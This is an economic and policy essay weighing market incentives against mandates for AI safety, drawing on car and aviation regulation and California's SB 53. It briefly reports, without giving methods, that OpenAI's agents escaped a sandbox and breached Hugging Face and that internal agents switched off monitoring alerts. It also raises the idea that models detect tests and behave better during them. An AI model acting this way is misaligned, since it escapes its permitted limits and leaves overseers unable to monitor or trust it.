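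Insurers would also need someone to check how developers behave. CSIS recommends licensed auditors, and Connecticut will try up to five of them in a voluntary scheme from July 2027. Judges and juries there can weigh a passing result as evidence in a business's favour. A bill in Ohio would presume that an approved company is not liable for the harms the audit covered. That presumption could reduce k if the audits are poor. Weil fears that developers will shop for lenient auditors, as banks shopped for good credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the auditors and that the Connecticut and Ohio plans forbid them to own shares in the companies they check. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that once auditors need licences, access to private systems and the power to suspend certificates, the scheme still depends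 on the state.

### Paying before anything goes wrong

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government insure developers against losses too large for anyone else to cover, and charge each developer a yearly fee based on its risk. In the running example, the fee would be $90 billion. The precaution would halve it, saving the company $45 billion. Adding the $5 billion saved in ordinary damages gives the company the full $50 billion incentive. Because the developer pays in advance, the fee, unlike a lawsuit, could discourage developers from taking even extinction risks.

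The fee depends entirely on the estimated risk. Trout would survey experts, including those who work for the developers, and reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn more for answers that are more common than predicted. This encourages honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. A fee of $90 billion a year would probably close any AI company now operating, which would be right if the risk were 1 per cent but a serious mistake if it were one in a million.

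Catastrophe bonds would leave investors to estimate the risk. A developer or its insurer borrows money from investors and keeps it in reserve, where it would remain even if the developer went bankrupt. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes to the victims and the investors lose it. In return for taking that risk, investors earn a high rate of interest. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests adding a surcharge that depends on each developer's safety practices. On a $10 billion bond, a developer that halved a 1 per cent risk might save about $50 million a year.

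Developers can already issue such bonds without anyone's permission. But the interest would pay for protecting third parties against losses that the developers would never have to cover, so their shareholders would gain little unless the law required the bonds or customers began to ask for them.

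## Cars and aircraft: when safety sold and when it was required

American officials have counted road deaths throughout the seventy years that companies have been selling car safety, so there is a long record for cars that AI lacks. Supporters of AI mandates point to seat belts and airbags, while opponents point to safety features that carmakers fitted before any law required them.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

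In September 1955 Ford began advertising the safety of its 1956 cars. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash, and buyers could add seat belts and padding. *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a history for the US car safety regulator, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 per cent and set aside a third of it for safety. In late December General Motors began to pull ahead in sales. Ford's managers ordered a return to style and performance in January, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety.

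Ronan thinks many people in the industry were wrong to conclude that "safety doesn't sell", a conclusion reported in The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. Sales fell by about a quarter across the industry in 1956, but Ford's share of new cars rose from 27.6 to 28.4 per cent, even though General Motors had restyled its Chevrolets and Ford had barely changed its own cars. Ford said that one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, compared with one in 25 who had ordered power steering in the first year it was offered. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, testified that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers who had been making about 50 a month.

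These figures suggest that the campaign did Ford no harm. But six buyers in seven turned down a device that Ford believed could halve the country's road deaths if every vehicle had it. Many drivers thought they were safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, but researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Another carmaker, Nash, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used.

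Buyers who wanted seat belts could not tell good ones from bad. In 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands, and two thirds failed, including some that dealers sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Aircraft belts had federal standards by then, and Ford followed them. The carmakers' trade association, which Ronan describes as dominated by General Motors, opposed an early attempt to agree on a standard for car belts.

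### What the 1966 law added

Congress passed a national car safety law in 1966, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), written for the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts saved 329,715 of them, more than half, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015).

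Kahane estimates how many lives safety equipment saved by working backwards from the deaths that happened. Suppose 381 drivers die in head-on crashes while wearing belts, in cars with airbags and collapsible steering columns. Earlier studies found that airbags prevent 25.3 per cent of such deaths, so 510 drivers would have died without them. Belts prevent 42 per cent, which brings the number to 879, and the steering column prevents 12.1 per cent, which brings it to 1,000. The equipment therefore saved 619 drivers. This calculation assumes the same crashes would have happened without the equipment, so it would miss any extra crashes that drivers cause because they feel safer.

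Kahane's total also includes equipment that carmakers fitted before a rule or without one, so it does not measure what the law achieved. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) tried to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of voluntary equipment for 1968 to 2019. The benefits in the table include the value of life and health as well as money saved.

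| Equipment on cars and light trucks | Cost (2019 dollars) | Benefits | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted voluntarily | $464 billion | $6.4 trillion | $13.80 |
| Attributed to federal standards | $586 billion | $10.9 trillion | $18.60 |

The second row shows that mandates brought benefits as well as costs. Even counting only economic losses such as medical bills, lost work and damaged cars, the equipment attributed to standards returned almost $4 for each dollar spent. But carmakers supplied more than a third of the benefits voluntarily. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* does not separate this voluntary share and credits the standards with all of the more than 860,000 lives saved in the period.

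The division depends on a debatable assumption. If 30 per cent of cars had a feature just before the regulator proposed requiring it, Simons and colleagues count 30 per cent as voluntary in every later year and credit the standard with the rest. This overstates the standard's effect if more carmakers would have adopted the feature anyway, and understates it if they fitted the feature early because they expected a rule. McNamara, for example, had warned inside Ford in the 1950s that government would step in if the industry did not.

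Installing safety equipment was also not enough. Kahane finds only one abrupt improvement in the safety of the average vehicle, between 1984 and 1988, when state laws led millions of people to start wearing seat belts that had been in their cars for years.

Airbags needed both regulation and market demand to become common. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s. When the Reagan administration scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic belts, the insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found the decision unlawful. A new rule took effect gradually from the late 1980s, and Chrysler then made driver's airbags standard in its American-built cars and advertised them heavily. Congress later made airbags compulsory. Early designs killed nearly 300 people, many of them children, partly because the federal test required bags powerful enough to stop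 an unbelted man.

### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. He found that the new rules had not reduced total road deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and others outside them died. In the abstract of his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he says more cautiously that the evidence is "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

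Drivers who expect less harm from a crash have less reason to slow down, but they would have to crash far more often to cancel the benefit of a good device. If belts cut the chance of dying in a crash by 40 per cent, crashes would have to rise by 67 per cent to bring deaths back to their original level. If a device cuts the chance by only 10 per cent, an 11 per cent rise would be enough.

Later studies mostly found less offsetting behavior than Peltzman did. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited research finding that seat belts and the new car designs had substantially reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no evidence of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation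 and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it.

Most of this research used national or state totals, which cannot show how individual drivers changed. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed individual drivers instead, and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on their collisions or injuries. It concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers also became more reckless as their cars became safer, though racing drivers are paid to use any safety margin to go faster.

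Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He says his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the effect.

Cafe Hayek (2006), a free-market economics blog, uses Peltzman's argument to oppose mandates. It argues that before regulation, people bought safer cars as they grew richer and deaths per mile fell, and that forcing more safety on drivers than they want only makes them drive less carefully. It concedes that pedestrians and cyclists may be harmed as a result. Drivers can respond the same way to safety features they choose for themselves, so safety supplied by the market can have the same drawback. Users may likewise give riskier work to an AI agent that reliably protects their files.

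### Ratings that changed what carmakers built

The market worked best after somebody measured safety and published the results. NHTSA has crash-tested new cars for consumers since 1979. No law requires a good rating, yet carmakers improved their cars to get one. Kahane found that those improvements saved lives among car occupants wearing seat belts, but he found no such saving for light trucks.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, runs tougher tests. In 2012 it began crashing cars so that only the outer quarter of the front hit a barrier, as when a car clips a tree. Only three of the first eleven luxury and near-luxury cars it tested did acceptably well. Manufacturers quickly redesigned their cars, but IIHS had tested only the driver's side. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, and only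 one did well enough to earn that rating again. IIHS then began to rate the passenger's side too. AI developers who decide what to fix based on published tests could leave similar gaps.

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, spread well before the law required it. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1995. About 29 per cent of 2006 models in the United States had it, and carmakers told NHTSA they planned to put it on 71 per cent by 2011. Research by IIHS had shown that it prevented many fatal crashes, and from 2007 only cars that offered it could win the institute's main safety award. The federal rule of 2007 brought it to the remaining cars. Under Simons and colleagues' method, much of the increase that carmakers had already planned counts as an effect of the rule. However, Congress had told NHTSA in 2005 to write a rule, so carmakers knew one was coming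 when they made those plans.

In March 2016 twenty carmakers, which together held more than 99 per cent of the US market, promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. IIHS and NHTSA negotiated the agreement, and IIHS expected it to make the brakes standard three years sooner than a rule would. All twenty had met the promise by the end of 2023. Voluntary action worked very well here, and faster than most regulation does. But older cars remain in use for many years. Traffic21's *Driver Warning Technologies and Partial Vehicle Automation* (2021) reports that 93 per cent of new vehicles on sale in 2018 had at least some crash-avoidance technology, but that it would take a decade to reach most vehicles on the road.

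The agreement did not require the brakes to recognise pedestrians. In April 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring this, in daylight and darkness, by September 2029. The carmakers' main trade group sued in January 2025 to overturn it.

### People outside the car

A heavier vehicle protects its own occupants better but makes crashes more dangerous for people in the cars it hits. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) compared crashes between vehicles of different weights, holding constant the weight of the vehicle that was struck. Its occupants were 40 to 50 per cent more likely to die if the other vehicle weighed an extra 1,000 pounds. Anderson and Auffhammer estimate that the accident costs drivers impose on others total $136 billion a year, more than the estimated social cost of US carbon emissions.

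NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities* covers 4.8 million collisions in eight states and reports that the average car on the road in 2008 was about 530 pounds heavier than twenty years earlier. Buying a heavier car was sensible, because someone surrounded by heavy vehicles is safer in another heavy one. But the result resembles that of the two labs that both skip testing, since each buyer's protection leaves other drivers worse off and gives them a reason to buy something heavier too.

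Carmakers have reduced one part of this harm without a rule requiring it. In 2003, after NHTSA had made the mismatch between SUVs and cars a priority, carmakers agreed to line up the crash-absorbing structures of the two. IIHS found that SUVs from 1989 to 1992 were 132 per cent more likely than cars to kill the driver of a car they hit. For models from 2013 to 2016, the difference was 28 per cent. Lower SUVs probably contributed to this improvement, and the threat of regulation may have too.

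Pedestrians have done worse. American drivers killed 4,109 pedestrians in 2009 and about 7,100 in 2024, an increase of more than 70 per cent. Vehicle design explains part of the increase, along with roads, darkness, speed and distraction. In a 2023 IIHS study of nearly 18,000 crashes, vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45 per cent more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit than those with low, sloping fronts. The economist Justin Tyndall estimated in 2024 that each extra 10 centimetres of front-end height raises a pedestrian's risk of death by 22 per cent, and that capping the height at 1.25 metres would save 509 lives a year, or about one pedestrian death in fourteen.

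Vehicles with tall fronts sell well, but the danger from those fronts falls on people other than the buyer. State laws make most drivers insure against injuring others, but many require only about $25,000 of cover per person. The US government values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. If a driver with $25,000 of cover has no other assets, liability covers less than 0.2 per cent of that value. In the first section's formula, *k* is then very close to zero.

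US regulators have also neglected these victims. About 99 per cent of the people in Kahane's total were inside cars or light trucks. Europe has required new car designs to pass pedestrian-impact tests since 2005, while NHTSA proposed a comparable standard only in September 2024. A mandate protects outsiders only if lawmakers write one for them, and the United States has many more car buyers than people campaigning for lower bonnets.

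Even a rule meant to protect outsiders can fail if nobody checks compliance properly. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Owners had no reason to notice the extra pollution on the road. Independent researchers found it by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and US regulators exposed the deception in 2015.

### How turbojets became safe

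When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to his warning by comparing AI to aircraft. LeCun wrote on X that nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make transatlantic jets safe, because they did not exist. He said decades of careful engineering and gradual improvement later made them safe. He expects AI to follow the same path, starting with systems much less capable than the ones Leike feared.

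Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a one in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a plane between 1968 and 1977, and a one in 13.7 million chance between 2018 and 2022. Engineers made most of this improvement, but they worked in a regulated market. The US aviation industry itself urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because its leaders believed that flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Since then, the government has had to approve each new type of airliner before an airline can carry passengers in it.

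To certify an aircraft, engineers must prove that it can survive particular failures. For a new jet engine, they break off a fan blade at full speed and show that the casing contains it. They also fire birds into a running engine. The tests are expensive, but because of them airlines don't have to rely on the manufacturer's advertising.

LeCun's example, the twin-engine jet that crosses oceans safely, depended on both better engines and a regulator's permission. From 1953 the US government generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case one engine failed. Airlines wanted to fly them on longer routes because two engines burn less fuel than three or four. In 1985 the regulator began to allow flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it raised the limit to 180 minutes for aircraft whose engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours.

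At that rate, an eight-hour flight with two engines has about one chance in 3,100 of losing one of them. The chance that the other fails during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000. Multiplying these gives about one double failure in 50 million flights, if the failures are independent. The rules therefore also try to stop the same mechanic from making the same mistake on both engines. Airlines paid for the reliability because they wanted cheaper flights, and the regulator made them demonstrate it before they could rely on it.

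Accident investigators found flaws that certification had missed. Britain's Comet, the first jet airliner in service, had passed its tests, but two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a Comet fuselage in a water tank until metal fatigue tore it open. They published their findings, which rival manufacturers used without paying. In the United States, accidents are investigated by a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not write the rules and can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Courts may not use its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have somewhat less reason to protect themselves.

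Airlines also had strong reasons to want safe planes. A crash destroys an expensive aircraft, kills its crew and passengers, and scares away other customers. *B* is therefore very large and visible, and most of the harm falls on people the airline does business with. Airlines had no such strong reason to reduce noise, which affects people who live near airports. The US government began setting noise limits for new jet designs in 1969, under a law Congress passed in 1968.

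Even these incentives failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had let a new flight-control system rely on a single sensor and kept the system out of the pilots' manual. It had also agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down what was new. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. The market did punish Boeing, which lost more than $20 billion, but neither the prospect of such losses nor the certificate prevented the second crash.

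### Which lessons apply to AI

Much of this experience should apply to ordinary faults in AI products. Agents make small mistakes often enough for buyers and testers to count them, and published comparisons could push developers to fix them, as crash ratings pushed carmakers. Testers would have to keep changing their tests, and the ratings would have to cover harm to strangers. Otherwise developers would have the same reason to neglect that harm as carmakers had to neglect the danger tall bonnets pose to people outside the car.

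Regulators or large customers could also copy the rule for twin-engine jets and let agents do riskier work only after their measured reliability on safer tasks has been high for a long time. But the calculation for two engines depended on the engines failing independently. A thousand copies of one AI model can all have the same fault, and during the Hugging Face breach hundreds of agents worked together. Adding more copies as a safeguard therefore gives much less protection than adding an engine.

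AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's consent and within limits that OpenAI helped set. Aviation also learns from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers, who receive some protection from penalties for honest mistakes. California's new law requires frontier developers to report certain serious incidents, but a confidential system could also collect reports of small incidents that no statute lists.

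LeCun's comparison is weakest for the catastrophes that worried Leike. The Comet crashes killed 56 people, but engineers could still find the fault and correct it. Cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year, yet Kahane could not include stability control in his 2004 estimate because cars with it had not yet been in enough crashes. If an AI disaster had a fixed chance of happening each year, ten years without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only chances above about 26 per cent a year. Engineers can break a fan blade on a test stand, but nobody can stage the loss of control of a superintelligence to learn from it. A model that detects a test may also behave better than it would in use, much as Volkswagen's diesels ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road.

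## California's SB 53: what a mandate added

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, is the first American safety law for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Regulators have had only eleven months to measure its effects, compared with decades for car safety rules. The law is still a useful test of the claim that mandates add only cost, because it required several things that leading developers were already doing.

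### Whom the law covers and what it requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Newer chips lower the cost, but few small companies will ever reach the threshold.

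The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Had the law applied a year earlier, Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million would have kept it out of this group, even though it was already one of the leading developers.

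| Duty | What leading developers did before 2026 | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly (large developers) | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one | A legal duty to follow it |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | Most did, but Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was about three weeks late | A deadline |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (large developers) | Each company decided what to tell officials | A schedule |
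| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Each company decided what to disclose | A deadline and a state office to receive the report |
| Give employees a way to report dangers, and do not punish them for it | People who knew about OpenAI's Superalignment team spoke anonymously, fearing for their jobs or shares | A right to sue over retaliation |

The first two duties mostly turned common practice into law, while the last three went further. Late amendments narrowed which employees qualify for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

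Only the state's attorney general can sue over the other duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the fine alone would rarely change an important decision, though the publicity of a lawsuit might.

### If companies already comply, what does the law cost?

Opponents of safety mandates tend to say both that companies already take sensible precautions and that the laws are expensive. A company that already does what a law requires has to do little more than document that work. If a company has to delay or change a product to comply, the law is requiring something the market had not supplied.

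In the first section's example of large harm to others, the firm spends $4 million on safety when $10 million would be best for society. A law requiring $3 million changes nothing, like a low standard in Tsoy's model. A law requiring $6 million costs the firm an extra $2 million. The firm recovers $1.33 million of that because its customers suffer fewer faults, and the expected harm to strangers falls by $7 million.

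However, a high cost does not prove that a rule is worth having. Where the harm to others is small, a law requiring $8 million in safety spending would cost the firm an extra $4 million and prevent only about $3.1 million of harm. The extra cost shows that the market had not supplied this much safety, but in this case the added safety is worth less than it costs.

A rule that changes nothing today could also stop companies from doing less later. SB 53 does this only weakly, because a company has to follow its framework but can rewrite it. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Making promises enforceable may discourage companies from making them, but that probably wasn't the main reason for Anthropic's withdrawal, since OpenAI had loosened its framework before Newsom signed the law and Anthropic blamed its competitors.

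### The case that even a mild law costs too much

Writing safety reports can take time away from safety work. If the reports occupy two people full-time, that is about 1 per cent of the roughly 200 people OpenAI employs on safety, but nearly everyone on the xAI team that worked on Grok's safety for most of 2025. A company with such a small team might neglect other work to write the reports, or it might hire more people, which would have been an improvement at xAI.

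Fixed costs are also a bigger burden for smaller companies, as in the earlier example of the $20 million audit. SB 53 limits this problem by exempting smaller developers from the framework and the quarterly summaries.

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, is more worried about many states passing different laws. At a panel on 1 December, he warned that inconsistent rules could lead some services to leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This risk is smaller where states pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks among state bills, including those in California, New York and Illinois, so one document might satisfy several of them.

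The largest cost figure in the debate comes from Schruers's group, whose economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It is little help in judging SB 53 because it covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier safety.

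Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article for the venture capital firm a16z, argue that many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh their local benefits. The firm invests in AI companies, so an independent estimate would be useful. The cost of SB 53 alone remains unclear. But the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which suggests that some people who are wary of regulation are not alarmed by the cost.

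The law could also become outdated quickly. If better methods halve the number of calculations needed for a given ability every year, then in three years a developer could build the equivalent of today's smallest frontier model with an eighth of the calculations, far below the law's threshold. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but under the final version the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. This change made the law more likely to fall behind.

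The most serious objection is that companies can comply fully without becoming safer. X filed its yearly risk reports in Europe, but the reports never mentioned Grok. In California, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The first eleven months

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The article says the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The National Law Review describes a somewhat broader reporting duty, which also covers theft of a model and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

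That last category may matter more than the breach. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether OpenAI had to report this to the state depends on what the agents did and how officials read the law. Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and do not have to publish them, so outsiders cannot use them to count accidents or compare companies.

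California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has had to demand information by subpoena instead. His lawsuit accuses OpenAI of responding with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to file a report by 4 August, 15 days after it connected the attack to its agents. That report would have added little, because OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July and published a detailed account in August. Reports would have been much more useful for the about 50 other incidents that Bonta says OpenAI never made public.

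Bonta's case also partly supports Jensen Huang's claim that existing laws apply to AI, since it relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws that are much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Under these laws, however, a court decides what counts as adequate after something has gone wrong, whereas a specific rule could define it for every developer beforehand.

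The best-known allegation that a company broke SB 53 came in February from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached that risk level, apparently without those safeguards. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report published with the model. It is unclear whether the attorney general has acted on the complaint.

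Under SB 53, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, when a year earlier it could only have accused the company of breaking a promise. But OpenAI had written the promise and could cite its own unclear wording in its defense. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

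Developers' documents have changed since January, but it is hard to say why. Anthropic's February policy introduced public risk reports every three to six months, which is close to how often SB 53 requires summaries for the state. The law may have encouraged this, or Anthropic may have wanted something to offer in place of its promise to pause. Comparing every developer's documents from before and after January would give better evidence of the law's effect, especially for companies such as xAI that had done less voluntarily and so had more to change.

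In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

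The first section's invented numbers give a rough idea of what such evidence is worth. Suppose lawmakers think the harm to others is equally likely to be small or large. With no rule, the average total cost to society is $19.6 million. The best single rule, which requires $7.9 million of spending, reduces this to $15.8 million. If lawmakers learned from disclosure which case they faced, they could set the right rule each time and reduce it to $15 million. The information is therefore worth $0.8 million in this example, but only if lawmakers act on it. That is much less than the $3.8 million the best single rule saves without it.

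### Stricter and looser designs

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Brookings, the bill would have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check who was using it and why. It would also have let the attorney general prosecute AI-related damage and created a new state division to oversee the rules. The bill originally included outside audits, but its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, left them out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

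Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by focusing on the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 has the same focus, so the veto did not solve that problem. The industry lobbied against SB 53 too, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened it as a result.

Wiener takes such opposition as a sign that the law is "actually doing something". This is a fair reply to the claim that companies already do everything the law requires, because they would then have little reason to lobby against it. But they might also be lobbying against the stricter law they expect next, or against slightly different versions of this one in all fifty states.

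| Design | Legal force | What it adds to market incentives |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published promises that the state can enforce |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Outside checks and prosecution for AI-related damage |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | An annual audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A joint public promise |

Illinois's annual audits fill the largest gap in SB 53. Auditors look for broken promises every year, while a whistleblower or journalist may only happen to notice one. In the first section's terms, an audit can raise *a*, the share of harm to buyers that the developer bears, if customers learn the result. It can also raise *k*, the share of harm to everyone else that the developer bears, if victims or officials use the findings in court.

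The White House accord of 29 September is closest to what Huang and Mark Zuckerberg say they want. Both signed it, as did Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* calls the accord a "statement of principles" under which the companies voluntarily adopt "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported at the time that it also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee.

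Because the companies signed the accord together, each has a little more reason to expect the others to be careful. But no one can enforce it, and a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. Voluntary promises can still have legal effects. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety are deceptive, and a developer that advertises controls it does not have could face similar claims.

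### Auditors, and buyers who believe them

By the start of October, Newsom had signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying the industry should not "grade its own homework".

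These laws could strengthen the market rather than replace it. Suppose businesses would pay $10 for an AI service from a careful developer and $6 for one from a careless developer, and that being careful costs the developer $1. If half the developers are careful but buyers can't tell which, each developer gets about $8, and a careful one could make $1 more by cutting corners. A perfectly reliable audit costing 50 cents would let careful developers charge $10, while careless ones would get $6. After paying for care and the audit, a careful developer would make $2.50 more than a careless one.

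A lenient auditor can destroy this reward. If 60 per cent of careless services also pass, buyers will pay only $8.50 for a certified service. Careless developers will average $7.50, because those that fail have to sell at $6. Careful developers will earn $1 more, which just covers the cost of being careful, so they gain nothing by it. This is why the independence standards matter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who spoke on the same panel as Schruers, said lawmakers there are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers replied that lawmakers first have to define what an audit should measure.

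Whom the audit protects also depends on what it measures. A bank has little reason to pay for a certificate showing that the developer contains its experiments. But if the same certificate covers prompt injection, a bank that requires it for its own protection gives the developer a reason to protect people who aren't its customers. American crash-test ratings could have given carmakers a similar reason to protect pedestrians if the tests had covered pedestrian safety.

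### Attempts to override the states

Federal officials and lawmakers have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 a White House plan called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, so SB 53 remains in force.

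The White House has still had some success in opposing state bills. In February it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Fiefia that closely resembled SB 53, which called for public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. A state House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

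In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A company could make the same complaint about a state law that takes three years to amend. In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the new audit laws.

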